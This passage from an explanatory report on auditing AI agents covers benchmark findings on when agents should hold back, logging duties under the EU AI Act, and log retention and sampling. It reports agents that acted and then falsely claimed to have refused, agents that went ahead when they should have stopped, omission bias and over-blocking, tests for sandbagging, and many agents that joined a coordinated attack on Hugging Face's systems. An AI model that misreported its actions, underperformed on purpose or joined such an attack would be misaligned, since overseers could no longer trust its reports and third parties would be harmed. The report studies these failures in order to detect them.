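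Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. The decision determines which cases later get a label such as "valid" or "fraudulent", so the labelled cases aren't representative of all cases. The same thing happens when a bank turns down a loan, because nobody finds out whether the applicant would have repaid it.

Complaints are a poor guide to how many refusals were wrong. Suppose the agent declined 2,000 of the 10,000 claims, 60 policyholders complained, and the insurer reversed 30 of those refusals. The reversals prove that at least 30 refusals, or 1.5%, were wrong. Half of the complaints succeeded, and if the same share of all refusals were wrong, the total would be 1,000. Neither figure is a good estimate, because people with strong claims, spare time or a solicitor are more likely to complain.

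The insurer could instead choose 100 of the 2,000 refusals at random and have experienced handlers decide them afresh. If they find that the agent should have paid 12, the estimated error rate is 12%, or about 240 of the 2,000 refusals. The 95% interval runs from about 7% to 20%, so the real number is probably between 140 and 400. This range is wide, but far more useful than the number of complaints. The handlers would have to re-examine about 400 refusals to halve its width.

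The handlers shouldn't know what the agent decided, because they might defer to it. They also need to be able to gather evidence, for example by phoning the plumber. But by the time of the review, the plumber may have forgotten the job and the policyholder may have replaced the floor. If the handlers find that 12 of the 100 refusals were wrong and can't reach a decision on another eight, the share of wrong refusals in the sample is between 12% and 20%, before allowing for chance. Leaving those eight out would mean assuming that they resemble the others.

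### Estimating what another policy would have done

Re-examination can show whether a refusal was justified, but some questions are about what would happen if the agent decided differently. For example, the insurer might want to know how many invalid claims it would pay if it paid everyone immediately. It can't estimate this from the claims it has already paid alone, because the agent selected the safer ones.

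Inverse-propensity weighting can correct for this if the agent sometimes pays claims of every kind. The propensity is the probability that the agent would take a particular action on a particular claim. An analyst gives each paid claim a weight of one divided by its propensity. Suppose that 1,000 claims include 500 clear ones, which the agent pays with a probability of 0.9, and 500 doubtful ones, which it pays with a probability of 0.1:

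| Kind of claim | Claims | Paid | Paid but invalid | Weight | Weighted number of invalid claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 500 | 450 | 9 | 1 / 0.9 | 10 |
| Doubtful | 500 | 50 | 20 | 1 / 0.1 | 200 |
| Total | 1,000 | 500 | 29 | | 210 |

Only 5.8% of the paid claims were invalid, but the weighted estimate is 210 out of 1,000, or 21%. Each doubtful claim that the agent paid stands for itself and nine similar ones that it didn't. In general, the estimate is

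(1 / *n*) × the sum of *y* / *p* over all paid claims,

where *n* is the number of all claims, *y* is 1 for an invalid claim and 0 for a valid one, and *p* is the probability that the agent would pay that claim.

The method requires that *p* is greater than zero for every claim. If the agent never pays doubtful claims, there are no paid ones to give extra weight to, and no formula can replace the missing evidence. A very small *p* makes the estimate unstable. If the agent paid only 1% of doubtful claims, it would pay about five, two of them invalid. Each would count as 100 claims, so one more invalid claim among them would raise the estimate by ten percentage points.

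The probabilities also have to account for what influenced the agent's decisions. If it tended to pay the doubtful claims with the most convincing photographs, and the analyst didn't allow for this, those 50 claims aren't a fair sample of the 500. The insurer could estimate the probabilities by rerunning claims, but this takes many runs, because an agent that declines a claim in each of 20 reruns could still have up to about a 14% chance of paying it.

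Creating the chance deliberately is more reliable. The insurer could pay a random one in twenty of the small claims that the agent would otherwise decline, record that probability, and follow up. With 1,500 such claims averaging £300, this would cost about £22,500. But it would be indefensible to decline valid claims at random to learn what happens to the policyholders, or to randomly let an agent delete files or disclose private data. For the most dangerous actions, the insurer therefore has to rely on tests in a copy of its systems.

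### How often do agents hold back when they should?

AgentAbstain is a test of this kind. Liu and colleagues built 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments. The tasks in each pair differ in one detail, which makes it right to act in one and wrong in the other. In one pair, for example, an agent is asked to write a briefing from a draft law, which should be the approved 2024 version. In the task where the agent should hold back, the file is marked 2024 but the official registry lists 2025.

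The detail can be in the instruction, the data or the tools. In 166 pairs, the agent could in principle spot the problem before acting, for instance because the request is ambiguous or no suitable tool exists. In the other 97, it finds the problem only by using tools, such as when a tool fails or two records conflict.

Half of the tasks are requests to change something, such as to send an email or delete a file. For these, a program checks whether the agent made the relevant state-changing call, and then a judge model, GPT-5.4, evaluates the agent's final message. To pass the version where it should hold back, the agent has to withhold the action and also refuse openly or ask for clarification. The other half are requests for information only, so they have no such call to check and are graded by the judge model alone.

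The main measure is the share of pairs in which the agent gets both versions right. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero. One that acts at random with probability *p* passes *p*(1 − *p*) of the pairs on average, which is at most 25%.

The best of the 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both versions right in 59.5% of pairs, and 13 models scored below 50%. The averages below give each of the eight kinds of problem equal weight:

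| Model | Acted when it should | Held back when it should | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 59.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 59.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% | 43.6% | 39.7% |
| Average of all 17 | 80.6% | 59.1% | 45.7% |

The two leading models are statistically tied, but they differ in how often they make each kind of mistake. Suppose that an agent should hold back on 40 of the insurer's 1,000 monthly claims, and that the models did as well on claims as on these tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro would wrongly go ahead on about 14 of the 40 and fail to act properly on about 91 of the other 960. Opus 4.7 would wrongly go ahead on about 8 and fail to act properly on about 226. Routine claims are probably easier than the benchmark, so both models would make fewer mistakes in practice, but the insurer would still have to decide which kind it minds more.

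Being good at a task didn't make a model better at recognising when not to do it. If the two abilities were independent, models would get both cases right in about 48% of pairs (multiplying the average scores, 0.806 × 0.591), slightly more than the 45.7% Liu and colleagues measured. Newer Claude and Gemini models were better than older ones at holding back, while newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models were better at acting but worse at holding back. On average, the models got the most pairs right (67%) when they lacked a suitable tool, and the fewest (28%) when the evidence conflicted.

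The failures bear directly on what someone can learn from a log. Among all the runs in which the agent should have held back, the outcomes were:

| | Agent refused or asked | Agent did neither |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld the action | 59.9% | 17.8% |
| Went ahead | 2.6% | 19.7% |

In the 17.8%, the agent did no harm but gave the user no sign that anything was wrong. Kimi K2.5 did this in 37.6% of its runs. If the invented insurer's agent behaved this way, a policyholder might wait weeks for an answer that wasn't coming.

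In the rarest and most misleading outcome, which occurred in 115 runs, the agent acted and then claimed to have held back. This happened in about one in ten of GPT-5.1's runs on tasks that involved changing something. Similarly, seven models cancelled a customer's flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Anyone who relied on the final messages would count such runs as refusals. The check on state-changing calls catches most of them, which is a good reason to compare every claimed refusal with the state of the systems involved.

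These percentages depend on how the benchmark defines when an agent should hold back. Software generated all the tasks and environments. Three people each reviewed the same 100 pairs and rated 94 to 98% of them well designed. But each model attempted each task only once, and the judge was one of the 17 models tested. The study also predates GPT-6 Astra and the other models released since the summer. Its division of failures into silent stops, wrong actions and false refusals will probably remain useful after the scores are out of date.

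### Two other studies of the same problem

Liu and colleagues compare their work with two concurrent studies. One, by Luo, Wen and Wang, makes some tasks impossible in existing tests of online shopping, command-line work and question answering. For example, the user might ask for an item that the shop doesn't stock. Luo, Wen and Wang measure whether agents stop and how quickly. Speed matters because an agent that eventually gives up may already have wasted money or changed files. AgentAbstain covers more kinds of problem, including high-stakes actions and conflicting evidence.

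The other is the paper by Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, which is mainly about prevention. They argue that agents have a "compliance bias", an incentive to proceed even when they lack the necessary information, evidence or permission. Benchmarks reinforce this bias by rewarding completed tasks. An agent that correctly guesses a missing record number scores as well as one that checked. They also cite Kapoor and colleagues, who observed that graders of web agents give zero both to an agent that holds back and to one that leaks a user's credit card.

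In a preliminary evaluation with 144 scenarios and seven model families, their checkpoint blocked 87.5 to 91% of hazardous actions and left 75 to 92% of authorised scenarios usable. If those rates held at the insurer, the checkpoint would obstruct 80 to 250 of every 1,000 legitimate tasks, and claims handlers would soon ask someone to switch it off. The researchers say the balance between safety and usability can be adjusted. The checkpoint also can't flag a claim on the basis of a rule that nobody wrote down, because people must specify in advance which information and permissions each action requires.

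### Do models prefer to do nothing?

Agents with compliance bias act too readily. In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) asked language models about moral dilemmas and found the opposite tendency, omission bias, which means judging harm from acting more harshly than equal harm from not acting.

To separate a preference for doing nothing from a view about the right result, the researchers present each dilemma in two versions. In one example, a friend can kill a severely injured deer to end its suffering. In the first version, the friend waits for an instruction, and the researchers ask the model whether to give it. In the second, the friend is about to kill the deer, and they ask whether to intervene. If a model's answers consistently favor ending the deer's suffering, it should answer yes to the first and no to the second. A model that answers no to both has recommended doing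 nothing each time, although the deer is left suffering in the first version and killed in the second.

The eight models did this in an average of 30% of the 218 dilemmas, ranging from 6.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55.0% for Gemma 3 12B. In each model family tested at two sizes, the larger model did it less. But the researchers had chosen dilemmas on which simulated philosophers disagreed, because these seemed likely to bring out the bias. In a random selection from the wider pool, the average was about 17%.

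Some models have the reverse bias. Gemini 2.0 Flash answered yes to both versions in 22.7% of dilemmas. Prompting models to consider moral principles before answering reduced omission bias, though some of this improvement came with more answers favouring action in both versions.

These were yes-or-no answers about dilemmas, mostly from small or older models without tools, so they don't contradict the finding that agents often fail to hold back. The insurer may find the method more useful than the percentages. It could give its agent the same doubtful claim twice. In one version, the claim lapses unless the agent pays it, and in the other, the payment goes out automatically unless the agent stops it. An agent that thinks the claim is valid should pay it in the first version and let the payment go out in the second. If it does nothing in both, its inaction in the first version is weak evidence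 about the claim.

### Was the agent unwilling or unable?

An agent may also do nothing because it is unable to act. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian cite a finding by Zhu and colleagues that a program giving only empty responses scored 38% on the customer-service benchmark τ-bench, higher than GPT-4o. Presumably it passed the tasks where the correct outcome was to change nothing. On those tasks, an agent that can't act looks the same as one that carefully chooses not to.

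AgentAbstain's pairs help with this, because an agent that completes one version of a task and holds back in the other was probably able to act in both. Liu and colleagues therefore also look at only the pairs where a model completed the version that called for action. In those pairs, the median model still failed to hold back in the other version 41% of the time.

Suppose the insurer's agent asks policyholders to type out 30 of 100 photographed invoices. To find out whether the agent could have read them, an investigator can rerun those 30 claims in a copy of the system and tell the agent to give its best reading. If it reads 27 correctly, it could have done more than it did, but if it reads only five, asking was sensible. A correct reading shows that the agent can read that invoice. A failure is weaker evidence that it can't, because a different instruction might have worked.

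Even 27 correct readings wouldn't prove that the agent was sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). It might not have been confident in its readings, or the handling rules might have required it to ask when in doubt. To look for a strategic reason, the investigator can keep the invoices the same and change something that shouldn't affect their legibility, such as whether the agent is told that good results will lead to a heavier workload. If the agent asks about 30 invoices when it isn't told this and 60 when it is, inability to read them can't explain the difference.

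That would be strong evidence that the sentence influenced the agent, though not necessarily that it had a plan. Finding no difference would rule out only that motive. An agent that recognised the test might also behave differently from how it does at work. The log of the original run can't settle the question, because an agent may make the same request for a typed copy whether it couldn't read an invoice or chose not to.

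### The agent that stayed out of the attack

During the Hugging Face incident, one agent declined to join the others. It worked out that another agent probably controlled an account that had uploaded malicious datasets to run code on Hugging Face's systems. According to the paraphrase that Wijk and colleagues published, the agent that declined concluded that the activity was malicious and that it should stay away.

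Nobody would know about this refusal if OpenAI hadn't kept the agent's transcript with its chain of thought. There was no damage to investigate and no failed attempt in Hugging Face's logs. The reasoning may not give the full cause of the agent's restraint, but it shows that the agent had noticed the attack, so ignorance can't be the explanation.

About 500 of the 1,200 agents on the main message board never joined the attack, but not all of them refused. Wijk and colleagues found that the vast majority of agents using the board on the afternoon of 11 July took part. Many of the others had probably finished before the attack began, or were never asked to help. OpenAI also launched tens of thousands of agents in these experiments, and the investigators analysed only those that used the board, so an agent that came across signs of the board and left it alone wouldn't be included.

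To calculate a refusal rate, someone would first need to list the agents that received a request to join, based on the messages they had retrieved. A refusal would be easier to find if the agent had objected on the board, perhaps using one of the words the agents had adopted for managing shared work, such as HOLD, VETO or STOP. If an agent stayed away without posting, its run would look like that of an agent nobody had asked, unless its chain of thought was available.

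## How much should be recorded, and for whom?

A company that keeps full transcripts of every run also stores private letters, photographs of people's homes and a detailed account of its employees' work. Someone has to decide what to record, how long to keep it and who may read it. European law settles part of this for some companies.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, requires logging only for systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists high-risk uses, and National Law Review gives employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure as examples. Annex I covers AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices.

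The EU AI Act's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These records must help people recognise when a system may pose a risk or has changed substantially. They must also help the system's provider (which develops it or sells it under its own name) and its deployer (which uses it) to monitor it. The article specifies minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

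The EU AI Act requires providers (*Article 19*) and deployers (*Article 26*) to keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Financial institutions keep them with the records that financial services law already requires.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. The duties apply to a system already in use by the date for its category only if its design changes significantly afterwards, though systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

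The duties probably wouldn't apply to the invented insurer's claims agent, even if the insurer operated in the EU. Annex III includes risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, but not home-insurance claims. The duties would apply if the insurer used an agent to sort job applications.

### What do these duties leave open?

If that agent rejects an applicant, one company might log only the rejection and its time, while another might log every search the agent made. Both could claim to comply with Article 12, which doesn't mention tool calls, model reasoning or the person who authorised an action. Technical standards should eventually narrow this gap, but the preamble to the amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), acknowledges that they are behind schedule.

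Companies have to keep only the logs under their control. If the recruitment agent relies on another company's model and a third company's background checks, each company may have part of the record. The amended Act requires the system's provider and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. This should help, but it doesn't entitle the applicant to see a supplier's log. The requirement also exempts suppliers of free, open-source tools, unless they supply a general-purpose model.

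Six months may also be too short. The AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, has five years to pursue violations by the companies it supervises. It can order a company to keep its data, but the company may have lawfully deleted the logs before the order arrives. The AI Office's exclusive powers mostly cover systems whose provider also made the underlying model, and AI in very large online platforms. An employer that builds an agent on someone else's model would normally answer to a national authority instead.

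### The Singapore Consensus and technical standards

The 2026 Singapore Consensus has no legal force, but it recommends much more detailed records. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) produced it with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing agents. One is auditability, which means that authorised people must be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions during a run and afterwards.

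According to the report, developers should log inputs, outputs, outcomes, and tool calls with their parameters. They should also log reasoning, including rejected plans and how retrieved information influenced decisions, although a model's account of its reasoning is weaker evidence than a record of its tool calls. Users should be able to inspect what the agent did for them. When several agents work together, whoever runs the software that coordinates them should keep their records consistent.

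Bengio and colleagues conclude that regulators are converging on logs that are automatic, tamper-evident and detailed enough to reconstruct an agent's decisions. Their evidence that regulators want tamper-evident logs is thin, because none of the OECD, Chinese or EU provisions they quote for this principle mentions tampering. Their examples of tamper-evident logging, such as IBM's proposal to link every action to a cryptographic chain of evidence, come from companies.

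Technical standards for agents are at an earlier stage. Bengio and colleagues cite standards from the international bodies ISO and IEC that date from 2022 and 2023 and cover AI management, risk and terminology in general. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and its AI centre launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in 2026. The NIST work that Bengio and colleagues describe mainly concerns agents' identities, permissions and security, and some of it still consists of consultations and planned reports. None of it would give the insurer an agreed list of what to log.

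### A developer, an auditor and a neighbour

Suppose a leak came from the flat upstairs. The claims agent emails a repair company the upstairs neighbour's name and phone number, and the trace shows that the email went out at 11:20. Shi and DiFranzo point out that such a log can show that a message was sent, but not which request authorised the recipient, which policy allowed the message, whether it contained private data or who can retract it.

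Different people would need different information about this email:

| Reader | Question | Useful record |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Why did the agent include the number? | The whole run, with errors and the versions of the model and harness |
| Auditor | Was the agent allowed to share it? | The permissions and rules in force, any approvals, and evidence that nobody changed the log |
| Neighbour | What did the insurer share about me, and how can I correct it? | The email's contents about her, the insurer's justification, a reference number and a contact |

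The developer's record would give the neighbour too much information. She would have to search it for one email, and it would reveal the policyholder's claim to her. It could also reveal trade secrets. If the handling rules let the agent pay claims below £500 without photographs, anyone who read them could avoid providing photographs by claiming £490.

Shi and DiFranzo therefore recommend producing a separate view for each reader from one record, with the same identifier for the action in every view. The neighbour could then quote her reference number, and the auditor could find the permission that allowed that email.

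She first has to know that the email exists. According to the European Commission's official summary, *Article 26*, deployers of high-risk systems must inform people who are subject to AI-assisted decisions. But the neighbour isn't the subject of the claim decision, so this duty might not help her even if the agent were high-risk. Of the 63 documents that Shi and DiFranzo reviewed, 30 clearly discussed effects on third parties, but few offered those people notice or a way to object. One person did most of the classification, so another reader might have counted somewhat differently.

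### What does a full record cost?

Storage is cheap for the insurer. If each of its 1,000 monthly claims produces 50 megabytes of text, photographs and recordings, a year's claims take up 600 gigabytes. Storing them costs £12 a month, assuming a price of two pence per gigabyte a month. Agents that work through screenshots are more expensive to record. At the same price, a company with 100,000 runs a month, at 500 megabytes each, would pay £6,000 a month to keep the last six months of records.

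Reading the traces costs more. At 15 minutes per trace, the insurer's staff would need 250 hours to read those from one month's claims, more than the work of one and a half full-time employees. Having an AI read them would be cheaper, but someone would have to check its work.

The greatest risk of recording may be that someone steals or misuses the data. Bengio and colleagues cite Google's warning that logs become targets for attackers because they may contain sensitive inputs and tool parameters. A claims log could contain bank details, photographs of the insides of homes, and the dates when people are away.

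The log also records what employees do. Suppose a claims handler approved 40 of the agent's proposed refusals in 20 minutes. An auditor would want to know, because the handler can hardly have read them. But the same entries let a manager rank staff by speed or notice who overrules the agent most often. Handlers who know this may become reluctant to overrule it. Shi and DiFranzo cite research by Chappidi and colleagues, which found that keeping records for accountability can change how people work and provoke resistance. Under the EU AI Act, employers must inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. This makes the recording less secret but doesn't stop managers from using it in these ways.

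### Deleting, hiding and locking away data

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires organisations to collect only the personal data they need for a stated purpose and to keep them no longer than necessary. It also lets people demand erasure in some circumstances. The amended EU AI Act leaves these rules in place, and its six-month minimum does not apply where data protection law provides otherwise.

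The GDPR makes an exception for data needed in legal claims, so the insurer can usually keep the file on a disputed refusal. It would find it harder to justify keeping files on thousands of undisputed claims indefinitely in case one becomes useful.

Tests for bias involve a similar conflict. The amended AI Act lets companies, in exceptional cases, use sensitive data such as ethnic origin to find and correct bias. They must delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. An auditor who later doubts the test can't repeat it on the same data.

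There are several ways to reduce the exposure, but each weakens the record:

| Measure | What it preserves | What it sacrifices |
|---|---|---|
| Keep only a hash of a document | A way to check a copy that someone else produces | The contents, if no copy survives |
| Redact names and other personal details | The order of events and most of the text | Details that may explain the error, such as two customers with the same name |
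| Restrict access | The full record | Independent checking, if the insurer decides who gets access |
| Delete early | The full record, for a short time | Evidence for late complaints and slow changes |

Erasure can also interfere with a hash chain, because nobody can recompute an entry's fingerprint after the insurer deletes the entry's text. If the insurer stores the text separately and puts only its fingerprint in the chain, it can delete the text and still verify the chain.

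Short pieces of data need more protection, because someone could hash all 10,000 four-digit policy numbers and see which hash matches. The software should therefore add a long random number to the data before hashing it, and delete that number along with the data.

Shi and DiFranzo suggest setting different retention periods for different kinds of action and preserving the relevant records when a dispute begins. The insurer could, for example, keep every full trace for 60 days and then delete those that nobody has questioned. If a policyholder first complained in the fourth month, the full trace would already be gone.

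### What would a 1% sample catch?

Keeping a random sample of runs also reduces costs and exposure. Suppose a company keeps 1% of its runs and deletes the rest, and a fault occurs in 50 runs. The chance that it keeps at least one of the 50 is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39.5%. To raise that to 95%, it would have to keep nearly 6% of all runs. Even then, it would have traces of only about three of the 50 faulty runs on average, and most of the people affected would have no record to use in a complaint.

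A sample with no faults can also mislead. If 1% of runs are faulty, a random sample of 300 will contain no faults about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). Someone who reads 300 traces and finds nothing wrong can't rule out a fault rate of about 1%, which at the insurer would mean ten faulty claims a month. If the insurer kept traces for only 1% of its claims, it would take two and a half years to collect those 300.

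Sampling is even less useful when a run involves two companies. If the insurer and the repair company each keep 1% of runs, chosen independently, they will have both parts of only one shared run in 10,000. They could keep the same runs by selecting them based on the shared trace identifier, for example by keeping those whose hashed identifier ends in 00.

The insurer could instead keep every action that changes something, such as a payment, a refusal or an email, and delete the rest. The two methods find different faults:

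| Fault in 50 runs | 1% of runs, kept in full | Every state-changing action |
|---|---|---|
| The agent pays the wrong amount | 39.5% chance of keeping at least one | All 50 payments, but perhaps not the cause |
| The agent opens files it doesn't need | 39.5% chance of keeping at least one | None, because reading a file changes nothing |
| The agent fails to refer a claim | 39.5% chance of keeping at least one | All 50, by comparing referrals with a separate list |

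The second method is better for individual disputes because each policyholder can at least find the decision about her own claim. But the insurer needs complete records of some runs to learn why the agent paid the wrong amount, or whether it looks at private files. A sensible compromise would be to keep a record of every action that changes state and the information it was based on, along with complete records of every run that someone has questioned and a random sample of the rest.

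### Should outsiders be able to identify agents and see their logs?

Chan, in *Visibility into AI Agents*, argues for recording more by default. He summarises a 2024 paper that proposes activity logs, live monitoring and identifiers that show a bank or website it is dealing with an agent. The bank could then take extra precautions or refuse the transaction. Regulators could use combined data to measure how widely people use agents in different fields, and researchers could study the logs of several agents for problems that arise between them.

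The best argument for recording a wide range of data is that people may recognise harm only long after it happened. The investigators at OpenAI changed their account of who had coordinated the attack when they received more transcripts, and nobody could have known in advance which transcripts would matter.

Some companies already use identifiers. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its web requests, according to Bengio and colleagues, so websites can check that the requests came from that agent. They also report that China's internet regulator wants a central register where people can look up an agent's developer, capabilities and certification. The OpenID Foundation, a standards group, argues that an agent should identify itself as acting on behalf of its user, not log in as if it were the user. However, giving every agent a lasting identity is difficult because some systems create agents for a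 single task and delete them minutes later.

Chan raises serious objections to his own proposals. The records could reveal a great deal about users, and whoever collects the data might sell it or use it to spy on people. Services might accept only agents from approved companies, which could lock users into agents that serve them badly. For example, an insurer's website might block the open-source agent that a policyholder runs on her laptop to pursue her claim.

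He suggests limiting these measures to areas such as finance and law, or recording that an agent used a tool without recording the inputs and outputs. The latter record would let a regulator count agent payments while revealing little about the people involved, but it wouldn't help the policyholder with the warped floor, who needs to know what the agent read before it declined her claim.

The case for identifiers seems stronger than the case for sharing logs. With an identifier, a bank can find out which company is responsible for an agent without learning what the user asked it to do. The agent should probably use a different identifier with each service, because a bank, a shop and a clinic that all saw the same one could combine what they know about the user. The company running the agent could keep the detailed log and release the relevant part in a dispute, though someone independent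 would need the power to demand it.

Agents that people run themselves would remain a problem, because no intermediary company records what they do. Chan suggests that banks could require a digital signature from any agent that connects, and that cloud companies could investigate unusually heavy use of computing power. A signature requirement would keep out unsigned agents that identify themselves as agents, but not an agent that logs in with its user's password and passes for a person.
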